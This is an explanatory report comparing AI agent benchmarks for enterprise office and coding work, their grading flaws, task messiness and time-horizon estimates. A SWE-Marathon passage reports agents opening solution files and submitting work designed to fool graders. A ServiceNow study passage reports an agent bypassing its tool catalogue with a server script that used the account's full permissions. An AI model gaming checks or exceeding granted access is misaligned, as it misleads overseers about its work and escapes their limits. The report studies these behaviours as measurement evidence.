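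These figures include partial credit, so they are not success rates. According to Steel, which maintains another leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full, in a run for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from a subset of tasks that work offline. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reports 73.0% with partial credit for its own agent, Sai, but only 28.25% for whole tasks. The gap between Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 is about 5 points with partial credit and 13 points for whole tasks. The whole-task figure is more relevant to a company that wants to hand over a whole job.

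Agents may be slow even when they succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of realistic delays. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Eight business areas and 512 tools

In EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents call software tools instead of using a graphical interface, and the main difficulty is following business rules. ServiceNow's researchers built the benchmark with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, describes its own version in *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026). That version has 1,117 tasks in eight business areas, including human resources, customer service, IT service management and email. Its tools give agents 512 operations on 164 database tables.

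In one task, the agent prepares for an audit. It has to create a copy-protected folder, write four documents for it, and share the folder with two outside auditors until 28 February. It also has to mark two IT incidents as resolved without closing them and delete an old budget report. Claude Opus 4.8 finished in four turns because it ran many operations at the same time.

Five database queries then check the result, and all five must pass. An agent gets no credit if it closes the incidents instead of resolving them or leaves a fifth file in the folder. This is stricter than most partial-credit schemes, but it is not quite strict success. The checks Artificial Analysis lists cover the two incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access. They don't cover the text of the documents, so going by that list, an agent could pass with four empty files. They also don't cover the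 date access ends or the deletion of the old report.

Grading is all-or-nothing, so one failed check fails the whole task. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed 51% of the tasks. An agent with an independent 79% chance of passing each check would complete 49% of tasks with three checks and 31% of tasks with five.

ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench* (2026), a results page from the second quarter, gives the earliest score, 37.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The page still has a placeholder in fifth place, so it may not be final. When Artificial Analysis opened its leaderboard on 8 July, Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, so the rise from 37.4% can't be attributed entirely to better models.

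Five months later, the top of the list had hardly changed. In early December, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50.1%. The leaderboard also includes GPT-6.2 Astra, at least at low and medium effort, but neither entry is in the top three. Models that improved so much elsewhere have probably improved at least somewhat at office work too. Some of the tasks they still fail may have faults, or may depend on rules that current models consistently miss.

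The differences between business areas weakly favour the second explanation. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), and much higher in email (58%) and file storage (53%). Artificial Analysis describes the two lowest-scoring areas as structured and policy-heavy. But tasks in those areas may also be longer or have more checks, and nobody has published a tidy version of each task for comparison, so a score of 51% can't be used to measure friction.

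Taking more turns doesn't reliably help. Claude Fable 5 averaged 6.5 turns per task, while Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, averaged 17.4, partly because it sometimes got stuck calling the same tools repeatedly. Price is also a poor predictor of performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, completed 40% of the tasks at about one cent each, compared with 93 cents for Claude Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark in "oracle" mode. In research on tool use, this usually means the agent receives the operations it needs and doesn't have to search the whole catalogue. If that is true here, the scores don't measure one difficulty of working in a real company, which is choosing among hundreds of operations.

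OfficePrism suggests that this difficulty may be modest. Liu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and harness twice, once with a direct description of every operation and once with a search tool for finding operations. Scores were higher with the search tool for 30 combinations, lower for 19 and the same for one.

All 420 tasks in OfficePrism stay within a single business function, yet the best of 124 configurations completed only 76.4%, and the median was 67.9%. The need to coordinate different systems therefore can't explain every failure. Tasks with one direct request were the easiest for all 124 configurations. For 122 of them, tasks in which one lookup depends on another were easier than tasks that combine several demands, such as filtering records, acting on a condition and checking the result.

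### Diagnosing a fault from its traces

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) covers the work of engineers who keep a company's software running. Its 59 tasks involve Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. When something breaks, an engineer has to work out which of hundreds of linked components caused it.

In one task, customers can't reach an application's front page. The agent reads the alerts to find out when the problem began, then follows the records of individual requests to narrow it down to traffic at the front end. The cause is a network rule that blocks every port on the front-end service, and the agent submits the rule's name as its answer.

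The benchmark is about live incidents, but the agent works on a snapshot, a folder of saved logs and settings. An engineer on a real shift could restart a service to test a suspicion, and could also make the outage worse. The agent can do neither, so its score measures diagnosis, not repair.

An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct. The final score is the average over three attempts at each task. On incidents with a single cause, an agent that always named the cause plus one wrong component would score 50%, which is higher than any model scored at launch.

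Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%, compared with 46% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max. The announcement includes no human score, so it is unclear how well an experienced engineer would do with the same folder and no chance to test anything.

Agents lost some points because of how the graders chose to score answers. IBM used fault-injection software to cause certain faults, and traces of this software remain in the snapshot. An agent that names the software alongside the root cause loses points, even though the software did start the trouble. Models that investigated longest were especially likely to do this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. In a real company, nobody would have caused the fault on purpose, so agents would not lose points this way.

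### First and latest scores

The table lists the best single model for each benchmark. A dash means there is no later score to compare with the first.

| Benchmark | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | GPT-4o: 42.7% (2024) | – |
| WorkArena++, steps listed | GPT-4o with screenshots: 3.8% (2024) | – |
| WorkArena++, ticket only | All models: 0% (2024) | – |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude 3.5: 24% (2024) | – |
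| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4: 43.9% (July 2025) | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% (August 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | New in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 77.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% (September 2026) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.4% (spring 2026) | Claude Fable 5: 51.1% (December 2026) |
| ITBench-AA | Claude Opus 4.7: 47% (May 2026) | – |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their tasks, graders and ways of using the software differ. The 2024 rows are also a poor basis for claims about current agents. Artificial Analysis lists around forty evaluations on its site, but not WorkArena or TheAgentCompany.

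### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A benchmark can contain tasks that no agent could pass. The instructions may be ambiguous, a file may be missing, or the checking program may reject a correct answer. If 5 in every 100 tasks were like this, a perfect agent would score 95%. An agent that scored 86% would have completed about 91% of the 95 sound tasks, and the bad tasks would account for 5 of its 14 apparent failures. On a benchmark where agents already do well, a few bad tasks therefore make up a large part of the apparent failures.

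Faults of this kind are common. OSWorld needed more than 300 fixes for its 369 tasks. OfficePrism ran automatic checks on its drafts first, and human reviewers still reduced 852 candidates to 574, repairing some and removing those for which they couldn't recover a reproducible answer. The hidden solution can run without an error and still fail to solve the problem in the ticket.

Graders can be too strict or too lenient. Milsom concludes that incorrect evaluation has held back the testing of agents. He gives the example of a byte-by-byte file comparison, which would fail a correct spreadsheet if the agent had written a number in a slightly different format. His own graders require the right columns but tolerate small differences in how the numbers appear. A lenient grader can pass work that is unusable. The audit task above would reward an agent for four documents that no auditor could use.

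Grading with a language model avoids some of this rigidity but is less consistent. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which the verdicts changed with the context, the wording of the criteria and the choice of model. They therefore keep the model's verdict on the reply separate from the database check and require an agent to pass both.

A human baseline helps distinguish a hard task from a broken one. The volunteers' 93.9% on WorkArena++ showed that nearly all of the sampled tasks were possible, even for people who barely knew the software. Artificial Analysis gives no comparable figure for EnterpriseOps-Gym, where it would be most useful. If experienced staff completed 90% of the tasks that every leading model fails, the stalling of model scores near 51% would be strong evidence of a real weakness in the models, but if staff also failed most of those tasks, the benchmark would need repair.

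### Companies without a past

Even a benchmark with perfect tasks and graders would leave out much of the mess of real enterprise software, because its simulated company is new. It hasn't been through a merger, a change of supplier, or ten years of administrators adding exceptions and then leaving. The company in OfficePrism is also small, with 75 employees and at most about 17,000 records in any one task. WorkArena++ varies its setting with ten fictitious brands, but they differ only in their colours and logos, so an agent that has learned to place an order in one can place it in the others.

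Some benchmark builders have begun to add the missing complications. World of Workflows includes hidden workflows, and BizAgentBench includes expired policies and conditions on approval. Neither includes records that are wrong for reasons no one remembers.

The copies also leave out the delays in real work. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers its result from work that stays open because other people still have to respond or later events may change the outcome. A laptop order stays open because approvals take days and the laptop may arrive with the wrong graphics card. Tasks in these benchmarks end when the agent stops, so it never has to remember a request for a week or handle a rejection that arrives days later.

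A new copy of workplace software usually lacks the records a company builds up over years, which could raise or lower agents' scores. Those records would include contradictions and outdated documents, but also thousands of finished tickets from which an agent could learn how the company does things. Benchmark builders could test the effect by giving agents identical requests in two versions of the same copy, one with one year of records and one with ten.

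### Builders with something to sell

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the result. ServiceNow built WorkArena, WorkArena++ and EnterpriseOps-Gym around the kind of software it sells. IBM supplied the incidents and correct answers for ITBench-AA. OfficePrism comes partly from Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Simular helped create OSWorld 2.0 and competes on it. Yutori maintains a leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 and lists its own model there.

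It is hard to say whether this interest would raise or lower the scores. A software company may want to show that general-purpose agents struggle with its product, which makes its own tools look necessary, or that agents already use the product well. There is also good reason to have the company's engineers write the tasks, because they know better than outsiders what customers do with the software.

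Independent testing solves part of the problem. Artificial Analysis runs all models in the same harness, so no developer gains an advantage from a better harness. On OSWorld-Verified, the maintainers measured 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, one point above the 85.0% that Anthropic reported, according to R&D World. But independent testers still use the benchmark builder's tasks and definition of a correct result.

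Training can distort the results as well. WorkArena++ can generate thousands of worked solutions for training models. It reserves certain versions of the tasks for evaluation and recommends practising on other benchmarks, but has no way to enforce either. EnterpriseOps-Gym keeps some of its tasks private, and ITBench-AA holds back 19 of its 59. Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but training can still make it unusually familiar with one vendor's software, and it may then do worse in a company that has configured the same product differently.

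## Comparing clean coding tasks with messier ones

Subtracting an agent's score on an enterprise benchmark from its score on a coding benchmark doesn't reliably measure the effect of messiness, because the result depends on which coding benchmark is used. Claude Fable 5 completes 51.1% of the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests agents on business rules. According to Digital Applied (2026), it scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes and small changes to open-source programs. That is 44 percentage points higher. But it solves only 29.1% of the tasks in Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that also grades the quality of the code, which is 22 points lower than its EnterpriseOps-Gym score.

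The subtraction fails because the benchmarks differ in much more than messiness, including the length of their tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people need a median of about 112 seconds for a task in OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer through its screen. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR had outside programmers fix four of the easiest issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. An agent that solved 80% of each benchmark would be doing far longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified than in OSWorld.

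The benchmarks also use different grading standards. A SWE-bench task counts as solved if the new code passes the tests, even if the code is hard to maintain, whereas an agent can fail an EnterpriseOps-Gym task by leaving one extra file in a folder. Human scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. On OSWorld, the best agents now score higher than people did. The original human fixes in SWE-bench Verified all pass the tests, so an agent that scores 95% is still below the human standard.

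How long a task takes depends on who does it. In one of METR's own code projects, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes. Agents failed the task in all 30 runs. That failure looks surprising if the task is measured by the maintainer's time, but ordinary if it is measured by the contractor's.

Models don't necessarily rank the same way on the two kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 leads Mercor's coding benchmark by 20 points, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work, the same model scored 45.0% and came second to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 49.6%. The margins of error are about four points each, so the two may be level on office work, but Claude Fable 5 did not have the large lead it had in coding.

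A fairer comparison either allows for task length or keeps the tasks the same and changes only the grader. METR has tried both.

### Sixteen signs of a messy task

For its 2025 paper, METR rated the messiness of the software and research tasks it had already given to agents. Two contractors and a researcher judged whether each of sixteen factors was present in a task, and the task's messiness score was the number present. The table paraphrases six of the factors and gives an example of each from the laptop order.

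| Factor | A task has it if | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work | The supplier engraves the wrong laptop |
| Dynamic environment | Important things change even when the agent does nothing | An approver goes on leave |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect | The designer loses a secure phone after a hidden workflow runs |
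| Unstated scoring | The agent doesn't know how graders will weigh different goals | The manager wants both a low price and fast delivery |
| Implicit requirements | A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless | The standard model can't run the designer's software |
| No means of checking | The task offers no ready way to check the answer | The confirmation screen shows only that an order exists |

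The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks even after METR allowed for length. METR predicted each task's success rate from the time people needed for it, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional messiness factor lowered success by about 8 percentage points. On that estimate, an agent's success rate would be about 26 points lower on a task of average messiness than on a perfectly tidy task of the same length. The messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained, so most of the difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length has other causes.

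Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the task set. METR found no sign that agents had stopped improving on the messier half. If the same held in offices, messiness would delay useful agents without limiting what they could eventually do.

It is doubtful whether it holds there, because the set had so few very messy tasks. Tasks averaged 3.2 of METR's sixteen factors and none had more than 8, so many in the "messier" half must have had only a handful. The laptop order arguably has all six factors in the table. It also has two others, since it comes from real life and requires the agent to seek out information, so this ordinary office errand would tie with the messiest task in the set. The sixteen factors leave out some kinds of office mess, such as conflicting documents and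 approvals, and no task required a mouse.

The 8-point penalty can't be extrapolated very far either. Going from an average task to a research paper with a messiness score of 15 would lower an agent's success rate by about 96 percentage points, but most agents' success rates were below 96% to begin with.

METR also warns that it chose factors it expected to trouble the models of the time. This probably makes the penalty look too large, and the same factors may matter less for later models. But adjusting for task length can hide some of the difficulty that messiness causes. If scattered documents double the time a person needs, METR's method counts the task as longer and predicts that agents will do worse on it. The penalty then measures only how much more messiness hinders agents than people.

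In a small experiment in the same paper, METR made a messier version of a task in which agents had to find a fact in a collection of research documents. It replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final". People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%.

The difference came from the instructions. The tidy version got the document's name slightly wrong, asking about the "AR report" when the file was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. The messy version didn't name the report, so o1 searched more widely and found it more often. METR changed the instructions and the file names together, on one task and in about a hundred runs, so the experiment can't show that messy file names help agents. It does show that a person's sense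 of what is messy can be a poor guide to what will trip up an agent.

### Horizons for screens and for code

Another way to use a common scale is to estimate time horizons for different kinds of work, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) did for nine existing benchmarks. METR collected human task times and published scores for each benchmark, then calculated the time horizon that would produce each agent's score. The best agents had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competition mathematics and science questions, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes.

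METR found that time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were around two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Part of the gap came from clumsy mouse use. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which agents could read a page's underlying text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also covers only one of the seven kinds of messiness, the awkward interface. OSWorld's tasks don't depend on a company's hidden workflows or on facts that only a colleague knows.

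The two-minute figure is out of date. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the best single-model score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 43.9% to 86.0%. A rough calculation with METR's method, which treats every task as if it had the median length, gives a horizon of about 2 minutes for the earlier score and 21 minutes for the later one.

That is a tenfold rise in a year. Software horizons have also grown. The longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was 27 hours, which would still be about 80 times the 21-minute horizon on OSWorld. Both figures are uncertain. OSWorld has few tasks long enough to test a 21-minute horizon, and its faulty tasks lower the top scores. METR's 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks than the one it used in 2025.

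Agents could become more useful in offices even if the ratio stayed the same. Many tasks in office software take a person between two and twenty minutes, so an agent whose horizon grows from two minutes to twenty goes from failing at most of them to completing most of them. A further tenfold rise would matter less for these tasks, because the agent would already be completing most of them.

Time horizons also make sense only where longer tasks are harder. METR found that this is barely true of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Office work could have a similar problem. If an agent fails because it lacks one fact, a five-minute request that depends on that fact may be harder than a two-hour job with complete instructions.

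### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Grading the same tasks in two ways avoids the problem of length. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed a sample of its work by hand, none of it was ready to use. The update attributes this to problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality, and cautions that the study was small.

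METR followed it with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it into "main" makes it part of the official version. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, covering 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted or rejected each change and gave their main reason for each rejection.

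Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even with this adjustment, agents scored an average of 24 points lower when maintainers reviewed their code than they did on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

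Some of the rejected code was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some passed the tests without fixing the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

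METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. In some respects, METR made the test easier for the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and leaving out the automatic checks that a project would normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

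This comparison is the closest the coding research comes to measuring friction from unwritten standards, because the task and the code stay the same and only the judge changes. The 68% for human fixes also shows that part of the friction affects people, because maintainers disagree about what good code looks like. Office workers have similar disagreements about what makes a good summary or a sensible purchase.

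The study doesn't establish whether the gap is closing. Test scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

Senior SWE-Bench has more recent figures. It has a "basic" solve rate, which requires only that the code behaves correctly, and a "tasteful" one, which also takes into account a judge's view of the code and preferences about its design. These are the results from Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*:

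| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic rate and the lowest tasteful rate. Its tasteful rate is just over a quarter of its basic rate, while Claude Fable 5's is more than three-fifths. The loss from a stricter standard therefore depends heavily on the model, so it is hard to give a single measure of friction for all agents. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached a basic rate of 62.1%, according to Snorkel AI (2026), the company behind the benchmark.

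### Coding tasks that are long or broken

The high score on SWE-bench Verified comes from short tasks. In METR's sample, the original human fixes changed an average of only 17 lines of code. The benchmark is also contaminated, meaning that tasks or their solutions have leaked into the data used to train models. OpenAI concluded that it no longer usefully measured coding ability and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

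OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Agents helped to screen the tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect one. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

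If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed lenient tests with an incomplete fix, guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the original solution. So a high score on this benchmark is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

The faults arise because the written issue doesn't always contain what maintainers and contributors agreed. OpenAI explains that the issues and fixes came out of long conversations between them. The benchmark therefore presents messy teamwork as a clean task. When a hidden test checks a detail the issue doesn't mention, the agent is missing information, as with the designer's unmentioned graphics card, but it has nobody to ask.

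At the other extreme, some coding tasks are well specified but still far too long for most agents. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes in another programming language, and the result has to pass about 3,600 tests. Another is to build a working copy of the chat program Slack. An agent then uses the copy's interface to judge whether it works properly.

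In June 2026, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness completed more than 30% of the attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not Claude Fable 5, so the best current agents would probably do better.

Task length alone would predict roughly these scores. On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks, and most of the models in the study probably had shorter horizons. An office benchmark with long tasks could therefore produce similar scores even if the work weren't messy and every rule were written down.

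Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 of the failures. In 42%, the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Nobody had told the agents their time limit, which may account for some of the timeouts. All but two of these 526 failures showed signs that the agent hadn't checked its work properly, and better testing might have revealed the fault before submission. Agents therefore fail to check their work even on tasks where checking is possible, and checking is often much harder in an office.

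Some agents tried to get around the grader instead of doing the work. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a file that contained the solution. In 10.2%, it submitted something designed to fool the checks. GPT-5.5 did this in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark detected all 132 of these submissions, though the researchers note that it would have missed any cheating that left no trace. An ordinary company is unlikely to protect its ticketing system against cheating as carefully as the benchmark did.

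### The case against METR's graph

Much of this comparison relies on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that these estimates are so unreliable that METR's graph of rising time horizons supports no meaningful conclusion.

His main complaint is about the people METR timed. METR had roughly three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional network. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work could earn them more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Many people also worked outside their speciality and knew little about the project. All of this would make the tasks seem longer than they are for an experienced employee, and so make agents seem more capable than they are.

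The errors could also run in the opposite direction, making hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by someone who built one of the tasks, points out that people could give up on a task that was going badly, and that METR averaged only the successful attempts. The contributor has even less faith in the times METR estimated without a successful attempt. For one such task, the main evidence was the hours a tester reported, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if that number was higher.

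METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay. In a METR note that does not mention Witkin, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors answers similar criticisms. The author agrees that horizons are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. But the author defends the trend, arguing that moderate errors in the human times hardly change the slope because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. METR concedes elsewhere that its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

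If every human completion time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still grow at the same rate. At one doubling every seven months, agents would reach any given horizon about two years later than the graph implies. Witkin replies that the errors aren't uniform. Someone who knows the field may save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one, which would make the real trend shallower.

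In METR's original data, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If the task times were right at the short end but ten times too long at the long end, the trend would be shallower, with a doubling time of roughly ten months instead of seven. That would matter for a forecast, but agents would still be improving exponentially. The objection therefore weakens estimates of any one model's horizon much more than it weakens the claim that horizons are growing quickly.

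The evidence is also stronger for short tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks had no human timings, so it may have misjudged how much progress sped up that year. The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

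Witkin also raises the possibility that models saw some of the tasks or their solutions in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR took from its largest set. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public, so models may have remembered some of the answers. Nobody has checked whether the public tasks were mostly the tidier ones, but if they were, the comparison would exaggerate how much messiness hinders models.

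Witkin notes in the essay that no model in METR's graph succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin considers these the most realistic tasks and thinks the figure should have been the paper's headline result.

But the messier tasks were also longer, so the 30% reflects both length and messiness. On messy tasks that took people less than an hour, success had risen by 40 points by May 2025, so length must account for much of the low overall figure. The 8-point penalty for each factor is a better estimate of messiness's effect because it adjusts for length, though any errors in the human times would affect it. Separating messiness from length properly would take many short tasks with high messiness scores, and METR had very few.

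## Experiments that remove one source of difficulty at a time

An experiment can separate the effect of messiness from that of task length by giving agents the same tasks twice and changing one condition. In 2026, researchers tested the interface, hidden workflows and unstated facts this way. Working through screens barely lowered the strongest models' scores, while hidden workflows and unstated facts each lowered at least one model's score by about 26 percentage points.

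### Screens, tool catalogues and terminals

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compares three ways of using the same software. A browser agent uses the graphical interface. A catalogue agent uses the ready-made operations of a publicly available MCP server. A terminal agent runs commands that call the platform's API directly. The 729 tasks cover ServiceNow (330, adapted from WorkArena), the code-hosting platform GitLab (192) and ERPNext, which manages business records such as invoices and sales orders (207).

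The table gives each agent's success rate and average cost per task.

| Model | Screens | Tool catalogue | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% ($3.97) | 39.2% ($0.58) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% ($3.29) | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% ($0.43) | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% ($0.69) | 37.1% ($0.11) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

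Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so three of the four models showed no clear difference between using screens and using the terminal. Using screens cost two to eight times as much, because the agent has to read a long description of every page it visits.

The catalogue agents did badly mainly because their catalogues had gaps. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 were impossible with the catalogue. When asked to order an iPad Pro, for example, the catalogue agent found the item but had no operation for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. The terminal agent made several errors in its commands, but it used the error messages to correct them and placed the order.

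The researchers therefore also compared the agents on the 444 tasks that all three could in principle complete. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 60.0% with the catalogue, 78.7% through screens and 78.8% with the terminal, so missing operations explain about half of the original gap. Much of the rest came from operations that were too narrow. For example, an operation for creating an incident may let the agent fill in only a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens.

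In another check, the researchers replaced the whole catalogue with a single general command that can send any request to the API. Claude Opus 4.6 then completed 79.2% of the 729 tasks at $0.25 each, cheaper than any of the other three methods. The catalogue agents were held back by restrictions on how they could use the API rather than by the lack of a terminal.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. The researchers wrote a catalogue of 60 operations specifically for TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24.1% of the tasks with that catalogue and 50.6% with only a terminal. Claude 3.5 had completed 24% in 2024, but part of the rise to 50.6% may come from the researchers' repairs to the simulated colleagues.

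On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, the terminal raised the same model's success rate only from 24.2% to 30.0%. With every interface, agents mostly failed there because they left out requirements, misapplied professional rules or got numbers and formats wrong, mistakes that a better connection to the software doesn't fix.

Working through screens instead of a terminal didn't lower completion rates for most of the leading models, but it lowered them by about 20 percentage points for two smaller models that anyone can download. In the ServiceNow researchers' tests, Gemma 4 31B completed 25.0% of the tasks through screens and 46.1% with a terminal, and Qwen 3.6 27B completed 34.8% and 54.5%.

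In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had Gemini models navigate virtual buildings and mark objects in images, and found that scores differed by at most four points between working through a screen and working through an API. These aren't office tasks, but the result supports their view that the strongest agents now do about equally well either way, whereas two years ago screen-based agents were far behind. Of the seven kinds of messiness, the awkward interface probably limits current agents least.

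A few tasks still need a particular interface. Ten of the ServiceNow tasks require an administrator's agent to act as another user. Across the four main models, browser agents completed 95% of these tasks, while terminal agents completed none. The terminal agent sends what looks like the right command and receives a success code, but nothing changes because the setting depends on information stored in the browser. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that had both a browser and a terminal completed 81.4% of all tasks, slightly more than an agent with only one of them.

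Neither interface made agents reliable. The ServiceNow tasks come in 33 types, each with ten versions that differ only in details such as names and values. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all ten versions for 40.6% of the types with a terminal and 48.4% with screens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 9.1% and 15.6%. Even with Opus, a company could entirely hand over fewer than half of the types, although the average success rate was close to 80%.

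The study also offers some evidence that agents can learn a company's quirks as new employees do. When a terminal agent could keep notes between tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its average cost fell from $0.56 to $0.38. The notes recorded traps such as ERPNext's "so_required" setting, which, despite its name, allows invoices without a sales order when set to 1. Access to the official documentation barely changed overall success rates, which went from 72.7% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.7% to 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

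A narrow catalogue may not work as a safety measure. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent got around the catalogue's limits by creating a script that ran on the server with all the permissions of the agent's account. The researchers conclude that companies should restrict the account itself, because its permissions determine what any command can do.

### Workflows that agents can't see

An agent can have a working connection to the software and still not know what its actions trigger. Gupta and colleagues studied this in World of Workflows, a copy of ServiceNow with 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 smaller business rules.

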